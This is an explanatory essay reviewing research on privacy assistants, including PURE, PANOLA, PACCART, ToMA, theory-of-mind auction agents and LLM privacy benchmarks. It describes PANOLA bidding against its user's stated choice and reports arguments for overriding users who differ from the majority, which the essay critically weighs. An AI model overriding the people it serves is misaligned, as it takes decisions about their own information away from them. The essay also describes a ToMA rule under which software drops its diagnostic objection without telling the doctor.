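Most of the improvement comes from asking the user at all, and only a little from choosing the right cases to ask about. Kökciyan and Yolum's conclusion that the assistant correctly identifies ambiguous cases is therefore too strong, at least for the cautious group. The result is even worse for the first group, who allowed collection in more than 66% of scenarios. Always allowing it would have been much more accurate for them than the assistant deciding alone. The privacy paradox may be part of the reason, because the borrowed decisions came from people with similar *stated* concerns. Kökciyan and Yolum acknowledge that borrowing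 lowers accuracy, and suggest a lower threshold for users who share readily.

### PANOLA, which can depart from its user's choice

When PURE or the device assistant asks its user to decide, it accepts the decision, but PANOLA doesn't always. Ulusoy and Yolum (2022) designed PANOLA for content that concerns several people, whose assistants bid points for or against sharing it in an auction. An assistant whose bid changes the outcome loses points as a tax, leaving it fewer for later auctions.

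In the lecture, Yolum presented PANOLA as an assistant that learns from other people's assistants and overrides its user when the user's choices are out of line with society. *Privacy in Collaborative Systems*, a dissertation by Ulusoy (2022) that Yolum supervised, describes a narrower version with no access to other people's preferences. It learns from its own user's answers and from the result, bid and tax in each auction, so other people influence it only through the results.

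PANOLA chooses a range of bids, such as 0 to 6 or 14 to 20 points, by calculating how useful each range is for each outcome:

- utility = ½ × (average effectiveness + 1 − |confidence − midpoint of the range|)
- effectiveness = 1 − ((0.5 − V) × bid/M + F × tax/M)
- confidence = (1 − e^(−n/10)) × k/n

The midpoint is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and M is the highest possible bid. V is the importance of the content to the user and F is the user's willingness to conform, both between 0 and 0.5. The user has given n answers so far, k of them for the outcome in question. A winning bid is therefore more effective if it was low, and PANOLA bids higher as its user gives more answers and they become more consistent.

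In Ulusoy's example, low bids have had an average effectiveness of 0.3 and high bids 0.9. After a single "don't share", confidence is about 0.1. The low range scores 0.625 and the high range 0.575, so PANOLA bids low. After ten answers, eight of them "don't share", confidence is 0.5. The high range then scores 0.775 and the low range 0.475, so PANOLA bids high.

PANOLA can depart from the user's choice because it treats a new instruction as evidence of what the user wants, and that evidence may be wrong. Suppose Ben has said "don't share" six times and "share" once, and now says "share" again. PANOLA adds this answer to its tally and can still bid against sharing.

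Ulusoy tested this in simulations with five types of user, who differed in how much they knew about privacy and how often they bothered to answer. An assistant succeeded if it backed what its user really wanted and won the auction. Assistants with a fixed bid, which acted only when their user gave an answer, succeeded in 4% of cases for the least knowledgeable and motivated users and 42% for the most. With PANOLA, both groups reached about 76%. When everyone used PANOLA, the success rates for all five types were between 64% and 70%.

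This is a large and fairly equal improvement, but much of it comes from placing any bid at all. The fixed-bid assistants did nothing when their users were silent, and even an assistant that bid at random succeeded 40% of the time. The simulation also gives every user a true preference, which even the least knowledgeable users reveal slightly more often than not. Real people who don't know what they want may have no such preference.

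### Should an assistant defer or override?

Deferral fits the aim of augmenting human judgement fairly well, but it doesn't make difficult decisions easier, and it can become a burden. Someone who posts ten photos a week could easily answer questions about two or three of them, but being asked about a third of the sensors in a city would bring back the consent windows that people click away. Aycı and colleagues note that some users want to be involved while others are happy to let an assistant decide, so PURE lets each user set the threshold.

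Yolum defended letting an assistant override its user's judgement by asking whether the assistant of someone who neither knows nor cares much about privacy should be equally ignorant and unmotivated. She proposed letting it learn from others. One earlier assistant, for example, shared only content similar to what its user's friends shared. Fairness is another argument for overriding, because in Ulusoy's auctions the people who know and care most about privacy would otherwise win, to everyone else's disadvantage.

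Lack of motivation and lack of knowledge need different remedies, though. If Anna can't be bothered to answer, the assistant can act on her earlier answers without overriding her. If she answers without understanding the consequences, it can explain them and ask again. Neither case requires it to refuse. Ulusoy allows for a milder arrangement in which PANOLA suggests a bid and the user approves it.

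The objection from autonomy is that people are entitled to make unwise decisions about their own information. An assistant also can't easily tell an ignorant choice from an unusual one. Anna may want to help others feel less alone by posting about an illness that most people would hide. Yolum herself stresses that one person happily shares what another finds private, which is in tension with overriding people because they differ from the majority.

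Common practice is also a poor guide to what protects a user. Most people accept cookies without reading the notice, so an assistant that learned from them would accept cookies too. A person hiding from a violent former partner needs far more protection than her friends do, and an assistant that imitated them could put her in danger. Ulusoy later proposed identifying social norms from how groups of users behave and letting people choose whether to follow them. This largely avoids the objection from autonomy, though the norms could still be wrong.

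Overriding the user is probably most defensible when the assistant briefly delays an irreversible disclosure. Anna can still post a photo tomorrow, but she can't reliably take it back once others have copied it. A delay with an explanation protects her from a hasty mistake and still lets her decide. A flat refusal is easier to justify when the harm would fall on somebody else.

### What language models have changed

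These assistants are now outdated. PURE learned its two labels from 27,000 photos, and PEAK needed a fixed set of hand-named topics. A current multimodal model can describe a photo and discuss who might object to it without that training or a fixed topic list, so PURE's 89% is little evidence of what is possible in 2026.

Yolum's assistants mainly guarded the information their users gave to others, but people now also need protection from what their own assistant stores and passes on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* that asking for consent once in advance doesn't work for agents that keep collecting and using personal data as they act. Such an agent's memory is also a target, because an attacker may trick the agent into revealing it.

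Zhang and colleagues propose an agent that learns how its user weighs usefulness against privacy. It would represent each situation by the data's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the terms on which the data is shared. Including the recipient adds the audience information that PURE lacked. The agent would explain a trade-off in conversation, such as better recommendations in exchange for the use of old chats, and update its estimate of the user's preferences from the reply. It would then choose the action with the highest expected value for that user, and ask again only when it was very uncertain or the situation was new.

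The newer design therefore still defers to the user, and it keeps some of the difficulties of doing so. The agent would also learn from indirect signals, such as a user rephrasing a request more vaguely, so it could again mistake habits for wishes. It would need a reliable measure of its own uncertainty, and language models don't always act on their uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues present a framework but no experiment, so their work doesn't show that such an agent would ask about the right cases more often than Kökciyan and Yolum's assistant did. However, their agent aims to follow the user's own preferences and has no rule for overriding a user who differs from everybody else.

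## Agents that reason about what other people want

Anna, Ben, Chloe and David appear in the same party photo. Anna and David want to post it, but Ben and Chloe want to keep it private. This is a *multi-party privacy conflict*, a disagreement over sharing content that concerns several people. On most social networks, Anna can upload the photo anyway. Mosca (2020), in *Value-Aligned and Explainable Agents for Collective Decision Making*, cites evidence that most users have had such a conflict, with consequences ranging from mild embarrassment to losing a job. The people who had posted the material were generally willing to change who could see it once they knew of the problem, and wished they had known earlier. An assistant that predicted objections before content was posted could therefore prevent many of these conflicts.

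### Assistants that concede or argue

In 2018 Dilara Keküllüoğlu, Nadin Kökciyan and Yolum proposed assistants that take turns conceding, so that a user who gives way over one post can expect others to give way over a later one. Yolum's earlier assistants, such as these, didn't guess what other people wanted.

Other assistants argue with each other. *PACCART* (Di Scala and Yolum, 2023) builds on a system in which two assistants take turns adding arguments for and against sharing, and the first to run out loses. Unlike most bids in an auction, arguments give away information. If Ben's assistant objects that the photo would show his employer he wasn't ill that day, the other side learns that he lied. PACCART therefore sorts its arguments into levels, from harmless to sensitive, and moves on to the next level only with a set probability. If that probability is 75%, the chance that it can use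 the last level if needed is 42% with four levels (0.75³), but only 8% with ten (0.75⁹).

In more than a million simulated disputes, assistants that always chose the shortest useful argument won more often and revealed less. Otherwise, assistants that kept more secret won less often. Di Scala and Yolum also asked 105 people how far they would trust such an assistant, on a scale from 1 to 5. A basic version scored 2.9 and the full PACCART 3.5. When people rated the basic version again at the end, its score fell to 2.4, so some of PACCART's advantage may come from the comparison. The participants had only read descriptions of the assistants, and the eight with the strongest views on privacy gave every version an average of 2.1 or lower.

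### Turning beliefs into trust

An assistant that works with someone for months could collect thousands of beliefs about that person, too many to go through before each decision. People manage with summaries such as "I trust her". *TOMA* (Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues, 2025), which Yolum co-authored, proposes ToMA, a computational theory of mind framework that gives software similar summaries, called *abstractions*.

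Their running example is a software doctor and a human doctor who diagnose a patient together. The human interviews and examines the patient, and the software analyses the test results. ToMA describes the software's reasoning in epistemic logic, a formal language for knowledge and belief, in which knowledge is always true and beliefs may be false. The software arrives at trust as follows:

1. It knows that its partner is a doctor and that they are working together on a medical case.
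2. It believes a rule: if both of these things hold, it trusts its partner. In symbols, this is B<sub>A</sub>(Doctor(D) ∧ MedicalCollaboration(A, D) → Trust(A, D)), where B<sub>A</sub> means "the software believes".
3. Whatever it knows it also believes, and it believes whatever follows from its beliefs. It therefore believes that it trusts the doctor.

The doctor may want more than a job title before she trusts the software. The software concludes that she trusts it only if it believes that *she* believes it communicates well and has medical skills. This requires theory of mind, because the software has to apply her standard for trust instead of its own.

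A second set of rules connects abstractions to actions. If the doctor distrusts the software because she doesn't know what it can do, it demonstrates its abilities. If the patient has lied to the doctor and she still thinks he trusts her, the software warns her to treat the interview with caution and suggests consulting a colleague. If the software and the doctor disagree about the diagnosis, the software normally argues for its own, but it accepts hers when it trusts her highly.

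That last rule is worrying. In the example, the software gives in even though its test results point to a different disease and it has information that the patient distrusts the doctor. Yolum wants AI teammates that warn people of problems. Erdogan and colleagues mention a better option, in which the software accepts the diagnosis but explains that it would normally have objected, so the doctor at least knows about the objection.

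Rules can also contradict each other. If the doctor makes critical mistakes, one rule may require the software to stop trusting her, while the first rule still requires it to trust her because she is a doctor. The ToMA paper leaves the details of such conflicts open. Erdogan, Dignum and Verbrugge (2024), in *Effective Maintenance of Computational Theory of Mind for Human-AI Collaboration*, had already compared ways of keeping abstractions consistent in simulations of a medical scenario.

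Erdogan's doctoral thesis of May 2026, *Computational Theory of Mind for Effective Hybrid Intelligence*, proposes an architecture that keeps an agent's abstractions, theory of mind and goals consistent. It also introduces operators for relations between abstractions such as trust, respect and suspicion. An assistant might need these if, for example, it trusts someone's competence but suspects their motives. Erdogan tested the architecture in simulations and illustrated the operators with a case about privacy. The work on ToMA uses worked examples and handwritten rules, and does not include tests with doctors or patients.

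### How people bid over a group picture

The privacy agents are based more firmly on human behaviour. In *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions*, Aydın, Ulusoy and colleagues (2025) studied 40 people, who each took 16 photos of themselves imitating emojis and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Software then combined each photo with pictures of three strangers in a grid that looked like a video call.

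For each group picture, participants chose "share" or "not share" and bid between 1 and 20 credits. The auction worked like PANOLA's, with a tax of 5 credits, and the winning side also paid its bids. Participants then saw what the others had chosen, though not their bids, and could revise their own choice and bid. The other three players were software with preset choices and bids, which let the researchers control whether the participant was in the majority. This produced 640 cases:

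- Participants kept their first choice in 588 cases (92%).
- They switched from "share" to "not share" in 36 cases and the other way in 16. As a proportion of the first choices, that is 13% and 4%.
- They raised their bid without switching in 79 cases, 48 of them to keep the picture private.
- They lowered their bid in 160 cases, often to save credits for later.

People mostly fought for what they wanted and were more willing to switch towards privacy than towards publicity. Their reasons for switching are less clear. Of the 52 switches, 45 came after the participant had lost the first round, and in 34 of those the participant stood alone against the other three. These participants may have switched out of consideration for others or because they disliked being the odd one out.

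The stakes were also very low. Nobody posted the pictures, and a silly face in a grid of strangers is much less sensitive than an evening Ben wants to hide from his colleagues. Most of the people recruited had a master's degree or doctorate, and most were concerned about privacy.

### Four strategies for one photo

Erdogan, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy Conflicts with Computational Theory of Mind*, turned these patterns into software. Yolum is the last author, and the Hybrid Intelligence Centre funded both this work and the user study. They describe an agent as A = ⟨P, P′, F, G, U⟩:

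- P holds its user's willingness to share each kind of picture, from 1 to 5.
- P′ holds what the agent assumes about other people's willingness.
- G predicts the others' choices from P′.
- F decides what to choose and how much to bid.
- U updates P′ after the agent has seen what the others chose.

The simplest agent, ToM-0, has only P and F. It follows its user's rating and bids more when the preference is strong. The other agents predict what the majority wants and use the prediction in different ways:

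- The *majority-conforming* agent joins the predicted majority and bids low.
- The *preference-advocating* agent sticks to its user's preference. It bids high if it expects to be outnumbered and low otherwise.
- The *privacy-preserving* agent also bids high if its user wants privacy and the majority doesn't. But if its user wants to share and the majority doesn't, it switches to "not share" and bids low.

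In the party photo example, Anna's rating is 4, "likely to share", so her agent starts from "share" and a random bid between 2 and 10, say 8. It correctly predicts that Ben and Chloe will refuse and that David will agree. A low bid in this example is from 1 to 5 and a high one from 16 to 20, and the values used here are 3 and 17. The other three agents bid 10 each. In the last column, everybody wants the opposite.

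| Anna's agent | Anna and David want to share, Ben and Chloe don't | Ben and Chloe want to share, Anna and David don't |
|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | Bids 8 to share; private, 20 to 18 | Bids 8 for privacy; shared, 20 to 18 |
| Majority-conforming | Bids 3 for privacy; private, 23 to 10 | Bids 3 to share; shared, 23 to 10 |
| Preference-advocating | Bids 17 to share; shared, 27 to 20 | Bids 17 for privacy; private, 27 to 20 |
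| Privacy-preserving | Bids 3 for privacy; private, 23 to 10 | Bids 17 for privacy; private, 27 to 20 |

All three agents with theory of mind make the same prediction here, but the preference-advocating agent uses it to defeat Ben and Chloe, which costs 22 credits including the tax. The privacy-preserving agent comes closest to Yolum's "Fair enough", since it gives way when others want privacy and resists when they want publicity.

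The agents start by assuming that everyone else has their user's preferences. If Anna would happily share pictures like Ben's and Chloe's, her preference-advocating agent will expect them to agree, bid only 3 and lose by 20 to 13. Agents that learn correct this by keeping an estimate q of how likely others are to share a given kind of picture. After observing another agent's choice, they replace q with q′:

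- q′ = (1 − α)q + α if the other agent chose to share
- q′ = (1 − α)q if it didn't

The learning rate α was 0.1 in the experiments, so an estimate of 0.80 drops to 0.72 after one refusal and to 0.38 after seven in a row. The agent then predicts "share" with probability q.

This is a very thin theory of mind. It records what people chose but not why, and it uses the same estimate for everybody for each kind of picture, so it can't learn that Ben minds and David doesn't. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a separate model for each person. These agents don't use ToMA's abstractions, such as trust.

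### What the simulations found

Erdogan and colleagues ran ten simulations for each type of agent. In each simulation, one agent faced three others that followed their own preferences and bid fixed amounts of 5, 10 or 15. The agents made 1,000 decisions about random combinations of the 16 emoji pictures, with one round of bidding per decision. The table gives averages per 1,000 decisions. A violation means that the group shared a picture although the agent's user (or, in the last column, at least one other user) preferred not to.

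| Agent | On the winning side | Credits spent | Violations for its user | Violations for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | 607 | 5,022 | 190 | 365 |
| Majority-conforming | 628 | 1,806 | 249 | 376 |
| Majority-conforming, learning | 868 | 2,378 | 246 | 368 |
| Preference-advocating | 710 | 9,022 | 135 | 362 |
| Preference-advocating, learning | 783 | 8,763 | 106 | 375 |
| Privacy-preserving | 668 | 5,398 | 144 | 274 |
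| Privacy-preserving, learning | 818 | 5,363 | 110 | 225 |

The privacy-preserving agent with learning did best overall. Compared with ToM-0, it reduced violations by 42% for its own user and by 38% for the others, using only slightly more credits. The preference-advocating agent protected its own user about equally well but did not protect the others.

Erdogan and colleagues conclude that agents with theory of mind improve privacy for all parties, but only the privacy-preserving ones did. The majority-conforming agent left its user worse off than an agent with no theory of mind. Learning made it much better at joining the winning side but barely changed the privacy violations. The effect evidently depends on how the agent uses its knowledge of what other people want.

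The measure also favours cautious agents, because it counts pictures that the group shared against someone's wishes but not pictures that stayed private although someone wanted to share them. An agent that always bid for privacy might therefore score well without modelling anybody, and the simulations included no such agent. Comparing the two privacy-preserving agents is a fairer test of the theory of mind, because both have the same bias. Learning reduced violations by 23% for the user and 18% for the others at about the same cost, so better predictions seem to help.

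Whether this would hold against more capable opponents is untested. The three other agents never adapted, and no simulation put several agents with theory of mind in the same group. Ulusoy, by contrast, had tested PANOLA in groups where everybody used it. Two preference-advocating agents on opposite sides could easily bid each other up.

### One value or several?

These agents are value-aligned in a narrow sense, because they handle only privacy and represent how much each person values it as a number from 1 to 5. Anna might post out of friendship or ambition, but her agent only records that she doesn't mind sharing. The privacy-preserving agent also has a fixed rule that privacy comes first when the majority wants it. In the first version of the party photo, it votes against Anna's wish, following a value that its designers chose and she may not share.

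Francesca Mosca, then a doctoral student at King's College London, took a broader approach. Mosca, Such and McBurney (2020), in *Towards a Value-driven Explainable Agent for Collective Privacy*, used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which has four main dimensions: self-enhancement, self-transcendence (roughly, concern for others), conservation and openness to change. A questionnaire establishes how a user ranks them. For every possible audience, the user's agent then calculates

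score = utility × value promotion

Utility rises when people the user wants to reach can see the photo, and falls when they can't or when unwanted people can. Value promotion measures how well the chosen audience fits the user's values. The uploader's agent adds up everyone's scores and picks the audience with the highest total.

Suppose a public post has a utility of 1 for Anna and a friends-only post 0.6. If she cares a lot about others, their value scores might be 0.4 and 0.9. Multiplying utility by value score gives 0.40 for the public post and 0.54 for the friends-only post, so her agent prefers friends only. If she were more ambitious, it could prefer the public post. The agents can also settle on a compromise audience, whereas Erdogan's agents can only share or refuse.

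This design relies on a questionnaire about general values, which may be a poor guide to a decision about one party photo. The agents also have to reveal their scores, while Erdogan's reveal only a choice and a bid. Di Scala and Yolum similarly objected that ELVIRA, a later agent from Mosca's work, can't conceal anyone's preferences because it assumes that all agents share the same knowledge. Mosca and colleagues had not yet tested their design in 2020, but according to Erdogan and colleagues, a follow-up study found that it balanced users' interests and values better than existing methods and that users were satisfied with its explanations.

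### Do current language models manage this?

A language model that can discuss who might object to a photo won't necessarily act on those objections. Juneja, Albalak and colleagues (2025) argued in *MAGPIE* that deciding what to disclose depends on theory of mind, since an agent has to consider what the recipient already knows and what they might do with the information.

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 265 workplace scenarios where several people share one system. In one kind of task, the system has to account for an employee being unavailable from 10 to 11 without revealing that the reason is a medical appointment. A run failed if the system leaked something inappropriate, exposed a fact to the wrong user or missed a fact it needed. Even with strong instructions to protect privacy, between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed.

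When each user had a separate agent and the agents contacted each other directly, GPT-6 Astra failed in 80% of runs and Claude Fable 5.1 in 87%. This measure is strict, because a single violation makes a run a failure. Claude reached the correct decision in 71% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 42%. In about a fifth of cases, human annotators disagreed with the benchmark about who was allowed to see a fact, so some of the violations are debatable.

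With a single agent serving everyone, GPT-5.6 Sol could recognise obviously private information but often misjudged what the task required. It passed on only 0.2% of the personal details that had nothing to do with the task, but 36% of the private details attached to useful facts and 43% of the facts that looked relevant but weren't.

The users in PiSAs cooperate and have no conflicting goals, so the benchmark tests for leaks but not for disagreements like Anna and Ben's. Bakker and Pei (2026) come closer to that in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, where they tested 26 models that each served several users with different roles and preferences. Leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when the users' goals conflicted, and privacy violations increased as conversations went on.

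*MuPPET* (2026) found that models leak substantially more private information in group conversations than in conversations with one person. In a group, every fact has to be appropriate for every recipient, so five private facts and four people require 20 judgements. Existing defences helped somewhat, but they made the assistants less useful and didn't solve the problem of keeping track of who is who. Erdogan and colleagues plan to add a separate model of each person, which might help with that problem. The assistant would still need a good rule for what to do when one person says no and another says yes.
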